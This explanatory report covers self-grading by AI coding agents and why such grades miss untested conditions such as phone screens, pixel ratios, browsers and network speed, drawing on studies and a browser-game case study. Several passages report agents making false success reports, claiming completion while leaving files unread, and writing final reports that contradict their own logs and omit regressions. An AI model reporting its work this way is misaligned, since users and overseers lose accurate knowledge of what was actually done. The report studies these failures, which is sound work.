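# Self-grading in AI agents and the conditions it misses, such as performance on phones

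## What it means for an agent to grade its own work

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, a command line or a web browser, until it decides to stop. People use agents to write software, build websites and do tasks in a browser. An agent usually checks its work before handing it over, then tells the user how it turned out. A self-grade is any judgement a model makes of its own work, whether it comes as a number, a passing test or the word "done".

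Users rely on self-grades because checking everything an agent did would take much of the time the agent saved. But a self-grade reflects only what the agent checked. An agent that opens a new web page in a desktop-sized browser on a fast machine learns how the page behaves there, but not how it behaves on a phone with a weak signal. The conditions of use are the device, screen size, input method, browser, network and data with which people use the work. The tested conditions are those the agent reproduced in its check. A fault that appears only outside the tested conditions does not affect the self-grade.

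### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. It gives the model tools, passes it the results and determines when a run ends. The same model can do better or worse in a different harness, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an evaluation of "an agent" as an evaluation of the harness and model together.

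OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent. The model reads the request and writes a tool call, such as a command to run. The harness runs it, adds the output to the model's input and queries the model again. This repeats until the model ends the turn by writing a message to the user instead of another tool call.

Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent for a page where guests can book a table. The agent reads the existing site's files, writes a form and a small database, and starts the site on its own machine. It opens the page in a browser window 1,280 pixels wide, books a table for four on Friday and sees a confirmation appear. Then it writes, "The booking page is done and tested." The basic loop doesn't require the test booking. The run would have ended the same way if the agent had written that sentence right after saving the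 files.

According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide to the coding agent Claude Code, a run started by an ordinary prompt stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Such a run therefore includes a self-grade, even if the user never asks for one.

### What a self-grade controls

The agent's closing sentence determines what the user believes about the work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify item by item that a feature was complete and working. The agent answered that all 10 tasks were in place and that the whole chain worked. When the developer tried the feature, it immediately failed with a database error because a column it needed did not exist.

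When an agent writes its own tests, the results determine what it repairs. It goes back to the code if a test fails and can move on once they all pass. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) contrasts these temporary tests with the human-written ones already in a project, which reflect the developers' intentions. It also distinguishes the assertions in agents' test files, which pass or fail, from the print statements, which only display a value. A file full of print statements can run without an error and still have tested nothing in the strict sense.

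Scores are useful for qualities that no test can check, such as the look of the booking page. A threshold then determines whether the work passes. In a harness that Anthropic built for long programming runs, a separate grading agent scored each round of work on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and the work went back for repair if any one score was too low.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of success before, during and after coding tasks. In one example, the estimate was 72% before any code existed, 78% midway and 92% once the patch (the proposed code change) was complete. A reviewer instructed to look for problems still gave 85%, but the patch failed. If such estimates were reliable, a company could accept high-scoring patches automatically and send the rest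 to human reviewers. Kaddour and colleagues call that delegation dangerous if the estimates are poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the work succeeds. In their tests, some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

### Who does the grading

In same-session grading, the agent that did the work also grades it, with its full working history available. An agent that calls the booking page "done and tested" is grading its own work in this way. The history helps because it records what the agent ran. But it also contains the reasoning behind the agent's design, and Anthropic recommends a second agent for code review because a reviewer with fresh context is "less biased".

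In same-model grading, a fresh copy of the same model grades the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues used this arrangement for their after-the-fact reviews so that any difference between worker and grader came from the information each one had, not from unequal ability. Their graders had read-only access to the code. Under that restriction, a grader of the booking page could study the form and the patch but could not change anything to see what happened.

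An evaluator is a separate agent whose only job is to test and grade what another agent made. It may run on the same model as that agent, but it has different instructions and tools. The evaluator in Anthropic's harness clicked through the running application in a browser, although in early runs it was lenient and tested superficially. Claude Code offers a lighter version with its /goal command. The user writes a condition, and a second model checks it each time the working agent tries to stop.

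Hidden tests, which the agent never sees, run after it has stopped. They supply the real result, which researchers compare with the agent's self-grade. For the restaurant, a hidden test might submit a booking and then look for it in the database. Anthropic gives a similar example in which an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A false success report is an agent's statement that a task is done when an independent check shows that it is not.

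Hidden tests can also be wrong. Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests require it to be at a specific path, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails. Hidden tests also cover only some conditions. For example, a test that books a table through a desktop browser will pass a page even if phone users can't reach the button.

### Early work on self-evaluation

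Self-grading is older than today's agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can identify which of their own answers are right. They had a model answer a question, then gave it the question and its answer and asked it to label the answer true or false. The grade, P(True), was the probability the model gave to "true". When the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, graded an answer above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. This advantage grew with model size.

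The claim had limits. Without worked examples in the prompt, the grades were poorly calibrated and hovered around 50%. Models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability of knowing the answer, before giving one. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the share that were right as the training target. A model trained only on trivia scored 0.864 at separating new trivia questions it could answer from those it could not, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The score fell to 0.606 on a story-completion task, so the skill carried over only partly to work unlike the training material. Kaddour and colleagues later adapted the measure to agents as the "probability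 that I succeed", which depends on a series of edits and commands rather than one recalled fact.

In 2023 self-grades began to drive revision. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote a draft, criticised it and rewrote it, with access to all earlier drafts and comments. In the experiments, the loop ended after at most four rounds, or sooner if the model judged its draft good enough. *Self-Refine* reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points across seven tasks, but the gains were very uneven. GPT-4's preference score for dialogue replies rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on mathematics problems rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. On those problems, ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, so it rarely identified anything to fix. Gains on mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source told the model that an answer was wrong.

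Some of the reported gain may also come from the people who wrote the prompts, since examples of good criticism in a prompt determine much of what the grader will look for. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), which uses Self-Refine as a baseline, gives the model only generic feedback prompts, on the grounds that task-specific ones can artificially inflate performance. In the original Self-Refine experiments, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback and 31.2 with generic feedback when asked to reverse the sentiment of a text.

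Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, brought the loop closer to present-day agents. One component acts, a second scores the attempt, and a third writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which the agent keeps in memory for its next try. On questions about Wikipedia articles, the loop compared each attempt with the correct answer, so the agent was not grading itself. For programming, it did grade itself, writing up to six tests and submitting its code when they passed. Shinn and colleagues claimed 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 80% for GPT-4 alone.

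On MBPP, a similar set, the method did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone (77.1% against 80.1%), and Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Code that passed all the agent's own tests was still wrong 16.3% of the time on MBPP, against 1.4% on HumanEval. They noted that a test that accepts wrong code does more harm than one that rejects correct code, because the first ends the loop while the second leads to another round, in which the agent may spot the mistake. Self-written tests were still better than none. On 50 hard problems in the language Rust, the agent scored 60% with no loop and 52% when it had to reflect without tests, because it could not tell when to leave good code alone.

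A year later, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, used separate models to judge agents that operate websites and phones. The verdicts matched the benchmark's checks or human judgement in 74.4% to 92.9% of cases. In most experiments, the judge saw the instruction, the list of actions and only the last screenshot.

### The four steps of a self-grade

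A self-grade of the booking page, whatever its form, takes four steps. The agent chooses the conditions to test, gathers evidence under those conditions, judges the evidence and reports the result. Each step depends on the one before it, so an error in the first can remain even if the agent does the other three carefully.

An agent chooses the wrong conditions when it tests the page only in its wide desktop window. On a phone, the on-screen keyboard may cover the button that confirms the booking, so guests cannot book even though the agent made a real test booking and judged it correctly. Shinn and colleagues list functions whose output varies with the hardware among those that are hard to test with fixed inputs and outputs. The route a person takes through the software also matters. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised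 a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see everything. Search and refresh in the user's interface both still sent their own limit of 100, so the new default never applied.

The evidence for a grade can be missing altogether. For example, the agent may read the booking form's code, find nothing wrong and never submit a booking. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run.

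An agent's judgement fails when it has evidence of a fault but explains it away. For example, a test booking might take nine seconds to go through, and the agent might blame the delay on its own test server. Anthropic's evaluator did something similar in its early runs. It found real faults, decided they were minor and approved the work.

Even after a sound check, an agent's final report can mislead. If the agent made one booking at one screen size and writes "fully tested", the owner has no way to see how narrow the test was. Sometimes the report contradicts the agent's own records. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two benchmark tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although its log showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions that it had noted in the version it delivered. Across the study, nine reports on building or improving an agent lacked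 support in the record, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In this small sample, agents' admissions that work was unfinished were much more reliable than their claims to have finished.

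## How work passes the agent's check and fails in other conditions

An agent can test its work carefully and still deliver something broken, because a test only shows how the work behaves in the conditions the agent set up. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, built a browser game with faults of this kind. The agent found one of them only after changing its test conditions, and it explained why its earlier tests had missed the fault.

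### The Raccoon Heist experiment

In 2022 the software developer Simon Willison posted a description of Raccoon Heist, an imaginary computer game in which a team of raccoons carries out robberies. The language model GPT-3 had written the description, and an image generator had made a fake screenshot. In *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) gave both to the agent and asked it to build the game from a single prompt.

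The prompt called for a 3D browser game that was fun, a little surprising, pleasant to look at and "mobile-friendly (touch controls, works well on small screens)". Willison told the agent to make all further design decisions itself and to publish its progress often so he could preview it. He ran the whole project from his phone.

The agent began with a title page, added a copy of three.js (a programming library for 3D graphics in the browser) and generated images for the game's surfaces. It then opened the first version of the game in Chromium through Playwright, a tool that lets a program operate a browser, and took screenshots at desktop and phone widths. The player's raccoon was invisible at phone widths. The agent fixed this and took the raccoon's appearance on screen as confirmation that the fix had worked.

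For the third night of the game, the agent added a guard dog that tracks the player by scent. To test it, the agent used a debugging shortcut to place the player's raccoon six units from the dog, recorded the game state after two seconds and took a screenshot three seconds later. The screenshot shows the raccoon and the dog overlapping, but the on-screen message names a guard instead of the dog. According to the agent's build notes, the messages now distinguish the guard, the car headlights and the dog, so the agent may have noticed the mismatch and fixed it.

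In its final report, the agent claimed to have run automated playthroughs at desktop, portrait-phone and landscape-phone sizes. It also disclosed two faults, which it said it had fixed and added tests for in case they came back. On phones, the canvas (the rectangle in which the browser draws the game) had appeared at twice its proper size. On the screen that follows a successful night, a style rule meant for the title page's full-screen stars had also applied to the star rating, so the rating covered the "next night" button and intercepted every tap.

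Willison noticed a fault that the report left out. The agent had called its title picture "gorgeous", but on a desktop screen the page showed only the top third of the picture, which did not include the raccoon. The agent had tested at desktop size, but its praise was for the picture, and a good picture can still fit badly on a page. For example, if a page scales a 2:3 portrait image to fill a 16:9 window, only 37.5% of the image's height fits. Willison doesn't give the cause of the cropping or say whether the agent ever looked at the finished title page in a wide window.

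Willison confirmed that the game works on mobile and called it an impressive result for one prompt, but "not a good game". It was very easy. Each night lasts a fixed time, so a player who has collected everything can only wait for dawn. The other two raccoons are only decorative, although the original description was about a team. Automated tests are poorly suited to finding such weaknesses. For example, a test that moves the raccoon straight to the dog skips the waiting that bored Willison.

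The line about mobile in the prompt may have led the agent to test at phone sizes, but one run isn't enough to tell, since the agent might have done so anyway. Finding out would require running the prompt many times with the line and many times without it, then comparing how often the agent tested at phone sizes.

### How the canvas fault passed a test at ordinary resolution

The viewport is the area of the browser window where a page appears. Browsers measure it in CSS pixels, which look roughly the same size whatever the screen's pixel density. The device pixel ratio is the number of physical screen pixels along each side of one CSS pixel. web.dev's *Pixel-perfect rendering with devicePixelContentBox* explains that at a ratio of 2, one CSS pixel spans exactly two physical ones. At that ratio, a phone with a viewport 390 CSS pixels wide has 780 physical pixels across its screen.

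A canvas has a drawing buffer, which is the grid of pixels the game fills in, and a displayed size, which is the space it takes up on the page. The two can differ in size, and three.js' *Responsive Design* compares this to an image file of 128 by 64 pixels appearing on a page at 400 by 200. On a sharp screen, the buffer should be larger than the displayed size so that the picture uses all the physical pixels.

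In three.js, the setSize function normally handles both. It multiplies the requested width by the pixel ratio to get the buffer's width, then writes the unmultiplied width into the canvas's inline style, a list of display instructions attached to that one element. A version of the library for another programming language, documented in pub.dev's *setSize method*, still has the two steps as separate lines of commented-out code. Three.js has a setting that turns off the second step.

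According to the agent, another line of the game's code then assigned a value to cssText. The *CSSStyleDeclaration* page of MDN, a reference work for web developers, defines this property as the whole text of an element's inline style. Go Make Things' *the element.style.csstext property in vanilla js* shows that assigning a new value replaces all of that text, while appending keeps the old instructions. A programmer who wanted only to set the canvas's position could therefore delete its width and height by accident.

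When a canvas has no displayed size set, the browser uses the buffer's dimensions as its size in CSS pixels. The table shows the width at each step.

| Width of the canvas on a phone 390 CSS pixels wide | Pixel ratio 1 | Pixel ratio 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Width the game requests | 390 | 390 |
| Width of the drawing buffer | 390 | 780 |
| Displayed width with the sizing line in place | 390 | 390 |
| Displayed width after the code deletes that line | 390 | 780 |

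At a device pixel ratio of 1, the faulty code and the correct code produce the same picture. At a ratio of 2, the picture is twice as wide and twice as tall as the space for it, so the screen shows only a quarter of it. If the canvas starts at the top left, the middle of the picture lands in the bottom right corner of the screen.

The agent said it missed the fault because its desktop tests ran at a ratio of 1, which "masked it completely". As the table shows, a phone-sized window at the same ratio would also have hidden the fault. It appeared when the agent tested at a higher ratio, and the agent deserves credit for running that test and reporting the result.

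This history comes from the agent's own report. Willison published the session transcript and the code, but he doesn't retrace the debugging in his article. He confirms that the finished game works on a phone, which is consistent with the agent's account but doesn't show that the canvas was ever too large. The agent's explanation is technically sound, given the documented behaviour of three.js and cssText.

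The agent's description of the fault's reach is less reliable. It wrote that the canvas was twice its proper size "on any real phone", but many phones have a pixel ratio of 3, which would triple the size unless the code capped the ratio at 2. Developers often add that cap to reduce the load on the phone's graphics chip, so the claim could still be right. The fault would also have affected many people on computers, because most Macs and many Windows machines have high-density screens, according to three.js, and zooming in raises the ratio in any desktop browser. A desktop test at 200% zoom would have helped the agent find the fault, but a larger monitor wouldn't have.

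The code could also have avoided the problem by setting the displayed size in a stylesheet and preventing setSize from changing it, as three.js recommends. Assigning to cssText changes only inline styles, so it would not have removed a width set in the stylesheet.

### What a phone-sized window leaves out

Agents usually test for phones by emulation, making a desktop browser imitate some properties of a phone. Each property needs its own setting. Playwright has one setting for the viewport's width and height, another for the pixel ratio, and a third, isMobile, that turns on touch events and makes the browser apply the page's viewport tag.

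An agent that changes only the width therefore gets a narrow desktop browser, and the pixel ratio may well stay at 1. Playwright's command-line version uses that ratio by default, even on a computer with a high-density screen (cypris75, *Taking Retina (2x) Screenshots with Playwright CLI*). Playwright also has ready-made device profiles that change several settings together. The iPhone 14 profile has a viewport of 390 by 664, a pixel ratio of 3, touch input and the mobile setting switched on (reproduced in Allscreenshots' *Day 10*). An agent could describe either test as "a portrait-phone viewport", but only the test with the profile would have revealed the canvas fault.

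A missing viewport tag can cause a similar error. The tag is a line in a page's code that tells a phone's browser how wide to make the layout. Without it, a phone usually lays the page out for a desktop screen and shrinks it until the text is tiny. A desktop browser ignores the tag and uses the width of its window, so an agent that forgets the tag and checks the page in a narrow desktop window won't see the error.

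Even a full device profile omits some conditions of a real phone besides page speed, such as the keyboard that covers part of the screen when someone taps a text field. Developers call the remaining area the visual viewport, which MDN's *Visual viewport* defines as excluding on-screen keyboards. An emulated phone in a desktop browser has no such keyboard, so a booking test with the full iPhone profile would still miss the covered button on the restaurant's page.

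Some agents do not plan any test on a phone. *Fixing Canvas, Font, and Features for XKCD Jenga* (andrew, 2026), a session transcript published on Traces, shows Claude Opus 4.6 working on a browser version of Jenga, the game of pulling blocks out of a tower. The agent planned six checks: opening the page in a browser, seeing whether the tower stood, dragging a safe block, dragging a critical one, pressing the reset button and confirming that the page could run on a simple web host. The plan did not mention a phone or a second browser. The session's summary lists repairs to the canvas's resizing and to a font that had failed to load properly on iOS, the system on Apple's phones. Dragging blocks on a desktop could not have revealed the font problem.

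### Real quality and the self-grade as averages

The gap between an agent's self-grade and users' experience can be written as a comparison of two averages. All use of a product can be divided into conditions, such as "phone, Safari, pixel ratio 3". Each condition has a weight *w*, its share of all use, and a pass rate *p*, the share of attempts that succeed there.

Real quality = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

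An agent's self-grade averages pass rates over only the conditions it tested. Suppose 40% of visits to a booking page come from desktops, where the page always works, and 60% come from phones, where it always fails. The page's real quality, its pass rate across all visits, is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, or 40%. An agent that tests only on a desktop would grade it at 100%.

The size of the gap depends on two things. Let *c* be the share of use that the tested conditions cover, *G* the pass rate within them and *U* the pass rate everywhere else. If the agent weights the tested conditions by how often they occur, its self-grade is *G*, and real quality is *cG* + (1 − *c*)*U*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

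Self-grade − real quality = (1 − *c*)(*G* − *U*)

For the booking page, the gap is 0.6 × 1, or 60 percentage points. If phone bookings worked 90% of the time, it would be only 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 points. Leaving out a condition therefore distorts the grade only to the extent that the work behaves differently there. But the agent doesn't know *U*, because it hasn't tested the omitted conditions. If its self-grade is perfect but covers only 40% of use, real quality could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, whereas with 95% coverage it would be at least 95%.

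An agent's grade also depends on how it weights the conditions it tests, even when it tests widely. An agent that tries three screen sizes and counts them equally will report 67% if the page fails on one of them, a phone held sideways. If only 5% of visits come from phones held that way and everything else works, the page works for 95% of visits, so the self-grade is too low.

An average can also hide a total failure for a small group. If 1% of guests use screen readers (software that reads a page aloud) and none of them can book, real quality drops by only one percentage point. The restaurant may reasonably set a minimum for each condition so that no group is shut out, whatever the average.

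The number of conditions grows quickly, since three viewport sizes, three pixel ratios and three browsers make 27 combinations. But many faults depend on just one property. The canvas fault appeared whenever the pixel ratio was above 1, so one test at a ratio of 2 would have exposed it at any screen size. A canvas 1,280 units wide would have appeared 2,560 units wide. Choosing a few tests that vary the right properties is therefore more useful than testing every combination. A later part of the report covers how to choose them.

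The formulas assume that the agent measures each pass rate correctly, but it may not, even in conditions it has tested. In *Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, Willison (2026) gave the prompt from the first experiment to OpenAI's coding agent, which built what he considered a much better game. But one eyeball of each raccoon in the game was a giant black sphere that hung over its head. The agent had reviewed screenshots during development, yet it didn't correct the fault until Willison asked about the spheres and told it to fix them. Testing more screen sizes would probably not have helped, because the fault was plain to see in an ordinary view of the game.

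### Browsers, data and other people

The choice of browser can matter even when an agent tests in several. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, June 2026) describes a stray horizontal scrollbar in a text box of software Willison was working on. He gave Claude Fable 5 a screenshot and asked it to find the cause. The agent tried Playwright's versions of Chrome, Firefox and WebKit, the engine Safari is built on, and could not reproduce the scrollbar in any of them. It even set Chrome to show scrollbars at all times.

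It then worked out that Willison's default browser was Safari, built a test page with four variants of the text box and opened it in the real Safari on his computer. To reach the dialog box with the fault, it temporarily edited the software's templates so that the page would trigger the keyboard shortcut automatically. The test in Safari confirmed the source of the fault. Partway through, the session had switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which found and tested a two-line fix.

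The agent kept looking because Willison's screenshot proved the fault existed. An agent checking its own new text box in the same three Playwright browsers would have seen no scrollbar and had no reason to continue. The search was also expensive for such a small repair, at about $12 in full-price model use. It was possible only because the agent ran on Willison's own computer and could open his browsers.

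Browsers can display the same code differently even when the code has no faults. In an entry in *84 posts tagged “tools”* (Willison, 2026), the same drop-down box has a white background in Chrome and a grey one in Safari and Firefox, and its size varies slightly. A layout that depends on the exact width of such a box can fit in one browser but not in another.

A fault can also depend on the combination of hardware and browser. A post on the site Paxal, which doesn't identify an agent as the programmer, describes a graphics page that used the name of the computer's graphics chip to decide how much detail to draw. On a computer with a weak Intel chip, Chrome supplied the name and the page cut its resolution to three-quarters, which triggered an error in the canvas's size and made the page fail. The page worked in Firefox on the same computer because Firefox didn't supply the name, so the page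 used its settings for an average computer. Chrome on a faster computer would not have shown the fault either, because the page would have drawn at full resolution.

Test data is usually short and tidy. A post on DEV Community describes a prize wheel, drawn on a canvas, into which a user typed thirty names. When he opened it on his phone, the names were very small. The post calls the user "the operator", which suggests that an agent wrote it, although this isn't certain. With thirty names, each gets 12 degrees of the circle, compared with 60 degrees for six names. The text was small because three thresholds in the layout were wrong for thirty slices on a high-density phone screen. Raising the font size would have changed nothing, because the text was already at the maximum the code allowed. Six names on a phone or thirty on a desktop might have looked acceptable, so a test that changed only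 one condition could have missed the problem.

Work can also fail when data is missing. A page that lists the restaurant's bookings may work well with the agent's sample entries but show an error on opening day, when there are no bookings. Similarly, when the yard in Raccoon Heist had nothing left to collect, the game kept running but gave the player nothing to do.

Some faults also appear only after the user has done something else in the software. In Raccoon Heist, the star rating blocked the "next night" button only after the player had won a night. A test that used a debugging shortcut to jump to night three would never have needed the button. The agent did find this fault, and its final report lists progress from one night to the next as tested.

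A slow network can make software give wrong results as well as late ones. On the agent's own machine, a restaurant's booking page confirms a table almost at once. A guest with a weak signal may see nothing happen, tap the button again and end up with two bookings, unless the page blocks the second tap or the server detects the duplicate request.

Screenshots are little help in judging whether a page works for people who use screen readers. A sighted user may easily understand a button that shows only a tick, but if the button's code contains no label, a screen reader can announce it only as "button". A canvas game is a larger problem because the browser receives the scene as coloured pixels, with no text to read out.

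An agent that tests a restaurant's booking page with a single booking can't see what happens when two guests want the last table. The page checks for the first guest and finds one table free. Before that guest confirms, the page checks for the second guest and finds the same table free. Both then confirm, and the database stores two bookings for one table. Each booking would pass if tested alone, so the agent has to run both at the same time to see the fault.

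## Why a desktop test does not show how fast a page runs on a phone

A layout fault usually appears as soon as an agent sets the condition that triggers it. The oversized canvas in Raccoon Heist, for example, showed up once the agent raised the pixel ratio. Speed is harder to test because it depends on the hardware running the page, and no browser setting can give a laptop or a server the hardware of a phone. An agent can slow its browser down, but this imitates a phone well only for some kinds of work.

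### What decides speed on a phone

When a guest taps a button on a restaurant's booking page, the browser runs the page's JavaScript, works out the new layout and draws the result. Most of this happens on the main thread, where each task must finish before the next can start. Phone processors are usually slower than those in laptops, so each task takes longer and the guest waits longer for the page to respond to the next tap.

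The graphics chip draws 3D scenes and effects such as blurs and shadows. A phone's graphics chip is usually weaker than a computer's but may have more pixels to fill. A desktop window of 1,280 by 720 at a pixel ratio of 1 has about 0.9 million physical pixels. Playwright's emulated iPhone 14 has a ratio of 3 and about 2.3 million physical pixels. Capping the ratio at 2 would reduce that to about 1 million.

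Phones also have less memory. In its advice on mobile page speed, Shopify warns developers that large pages, high-resolution images and heavy scripts make a phone's browser more likely to discard files it has stored for reuse. A decoded image typically takes four bytes of memory per pixel, so a photo of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels needs about 48 megabytes, however small its file. A menu with ten such photos might fit easily in a laptop's memory but not in a cheap phone's.

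Most phones have no fan and slow their processors when they get hot, so a game can start smoothly and begin to stutter after ten minutes. A test that lasts a few seconds would not show this, even on a real phone.

The network matters most while a page loads. For tests, Shopify recommends a download speed of 1.6 megabits per second and a delay of 150 milliseconds for each round trip to the server. At that speed, a 2-megabyte picture takes 10 seconds to download.

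Speed also depends on the browser's engine, which runs the page's code and draws the result. Safari's and Chrome's engines can run the same code at different speeds, and some features work in only one of them.

### The time available for each frame

Animation has a strict time limit. At 60 frames a second, the browser has 1,000 ÷ 60, or 16.7 ms, to prepare each frame.

Suppose a scene in a game needs 6 ms of processor time per frame on a desktop and runs smoothly there. On a phone with a processor four times slower, it needs 24 ms, more than the 16.7 ms available per frame at 60 frames a second. If each late frame waits for the screen's next refresh, the phone shows only 30 frames a second.

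A scene that takes *t* ms per frame on the desktop meets the 16.7 ms limit per frame on a processor *s* times slower only if *s* × *t* is at most 16.7. For a phone four times slower, the desktop would have to finish each frame in about 4.2 ms. Some phones refresh their screens 120 times a second, and using the full rate would halve that to about 2.1 ms. The calculation covers only the processor, so a weak graphics chip could add delay.

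A frame-rate counter on a desktop wouldn't show the agent that a page will run slowly on a phone. Browsers normally draw no more often than the screen refreshes, so a 60-hertz screen shows 60 frames a second whether each frame takes 2 ms of work or 16 ms. The agent needs to record how long the work for each frame takes.

A test also needs to report more than the average frame time. If 90 frames out of 100 take 10 ms and the other ten take 80 ms, the average is 17 ms, very close to the limit, but the player sees repeated stutters. *Decomposing Browser Pipeline Architectures for DOM-Sourced Particle Effects* (2026), a study of animated effects on web pages, therefore reports the 95th percentile of frame time, which only the slowest 5% of frames exceed. In the example, that value is 80 ms.

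### What emulation reproduces

Chrome's developer tools (DevTools) include a device mode that emulates phones. In Chrome's documentation, *Simulate mobile devices with device mode*, Basques and Emelianova call it a "first-order approximation" and advise developers to use a real phone when in doubt. Microsoft's *Emulate mobile devices (Device Emulation)* gives nearly the same warning about the equivalent tool in Edge. Both say that emulation doesn't reproduce the architecture of phone processors, which differs from that of laptop and desktop processors.

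| Property of the phone | What desktop Chrome does when it emulates the phone |
|---|---|
| Screen size and pixel ratio | Uses the phone's values |
| Touch | Sends touch events to the page |
| Processor speed | Slows the main thread, if the tester turns this on |
| Network speed | Slows the connection, if the tester turns this on |
| Graphics chip | Uses the computer's chip at full speed |
| Heat, disk speed and memory bandwidth | Keeps the computer's behaviour |
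| Browser engine | Uses Chrome's engine, even for an iPhone or iPad |

Emulating an Apple device on a desktop can hide browser faults. DebugBear, a company that sells website speed tests, notes that an emulated iPad will run a feature that Safari lacks, because the browser underneath is Chrome. Playwright's version of WebKit, the engine Safari uses, can help an agent find some of these faults, but it still runs on the computer's processor and graphics chip, so its timings don't match an iPhone's.

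Throttling means artificially slowing the processor. Kenny (2025) explains in *More accurate DevTools performance debugging using real-world data* that Chrome does this by starting a separate thread that repeatedly pauses the page's main thread for short bursts. For a fourfold slowdown, the main thread is paused about 75% of the time, so 10 ms of work takes 40 ms.

Kenny timed a click that added many new elements to a page. It took 67 ms on his desktop machine and 189 ms on a real mid-range phone. With throttling set to imitate a mid-range phone, it took 211 ms, close to the time on the real one.

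He then gave the new elements heavy shadows and blurs. The throttled desktop took 270 ms, but the phone took 620 ms. Chrome handles graphics work in a separate process, which throttling leaves at full speed, so the test missed about 300 ms of work by the phone's graphics chip. The demonstration used one page and one phone, and the size of the error will vary. But it shows that throttling can be accurate for one version of a page and far off for another that differs only in its visual effects.

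### Screenshots and sandboxes

A screenshot doesn't show speed because it records only one moment. Screenshots of two fully loaded pages can be identical even if one page took half a second to load and the other took nine. A series of screenshots isn't much better. In Raccoon Heist, an image taken three seconds into the guard dog's chase could look the same at 60 frames a second as at 12.

Some automated checks have the same gap. *CreativeGame* (2026) describes a system that generates browser games and has a validator to check them. The validator can open each game in a browser, wait for the canvas to paint and send some basic inputs. It marks the game "playable" if the canvas paints and the browser logs no errors, so a game that draws two frames a second could pass.

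*WebViSE* (2026), a study of website generation, describes scoring that gives the judging model continuous video of the site along with screenshots and logs. Video is more useful than screenshots because the judge could see stuttering in it, but only stuttering that occurred on the machine that made the recording.

An agent often tests a page in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its actions away from other systems. Many sandboxes run on servers without a screen or graphics chip. The browser then runs headless (without a visible window), and Chromium may use SwiftShader, which does the graphics chip's work on the main processor. This software rendering can be very slow for 3D scenes.

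A sandbox can therefore make a page seem faster or slower than it would be on a phone. A booking page may seem faster because the server has a fast processor and the page doesn't travel over a mobile network. A 3D game may seem slower because the sandbox, unlike the phone, has no graphics chip. If an agent trusts the slow result, it might remove detail that a phone could have drawn easily, but if it blames the sandbox, it might overlook a game that really is slow.

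*Decomposing Browser Pipeline Architectures for DOM-Sourced Particle Effects* avoided this problem by taking its main measurements in a visible browser on a laptop with a graphics chip, with ten repetitions of each. It also had results from a headless session with SwiftShader but excluded them from its ranking of WebGL, the browser technology for 3D graphics. An agent without access to a graphics chip can't make the same measurements, so it should report a 3D game's speed on phones as untested.

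### Measures an agent can run

An agent can still learn a good deal about ordinary pages, most simply by turning on throttling. According to Basques and Emelianova, device mode's "mid-tier mobile" setting makes the processor four times slower and imitates a fast 3G connection, while "low-end mobile" makes it six times slower and imitates slow 3G.

These slowdowns are relative to the computer running the test. If a task takes 6 ms on a fast laptop and 12 ms on a busy server, fourfold throttling raises that to 24 ms on the laptop and 48 ms on the server. Chrome 134 and later can measure the computer's speed and calculate suitable settings. On Kenny's machine, the setting for a mid-range phone was 3.7. An agent that uses a fixed value of 4 on an unknown server can't be sure which phone, if any, it is imitating.

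Lighthouse, Google's free tool for auditing web pages, loads a page and scores it from 0 to 100 on performance, accessibility and other qualities. The performance score combines several measurements, including how soon the main content appears and how long scripts keep the main thread busy. Lighthouse runs without a person at the screen, so an agent can use it after every change.

The Core Web Vitals are Google's main measures of how a page feels to its users. The table gives the limits for a good result, taken from the *Performance* chapter of the Web Almanac, a regular survey of the web.

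| Measure | What it covers | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Contentful Paint (LCP) | Time until the largest visible element appears | 2.5 seconds or less |
| Interaction to Next Paint (INP) | Delay between a tap or click and the next update of the screen | 200 ms or less |
| Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS) | Unexpected movement of the layout | 0.1 or less |

Google's (2026) report of 30 April on one website used the same limits for LCP and INP. It classed an LCP above 4 seconds or an INP above 500 ms as poor, with "needs improvement" between good and poor.

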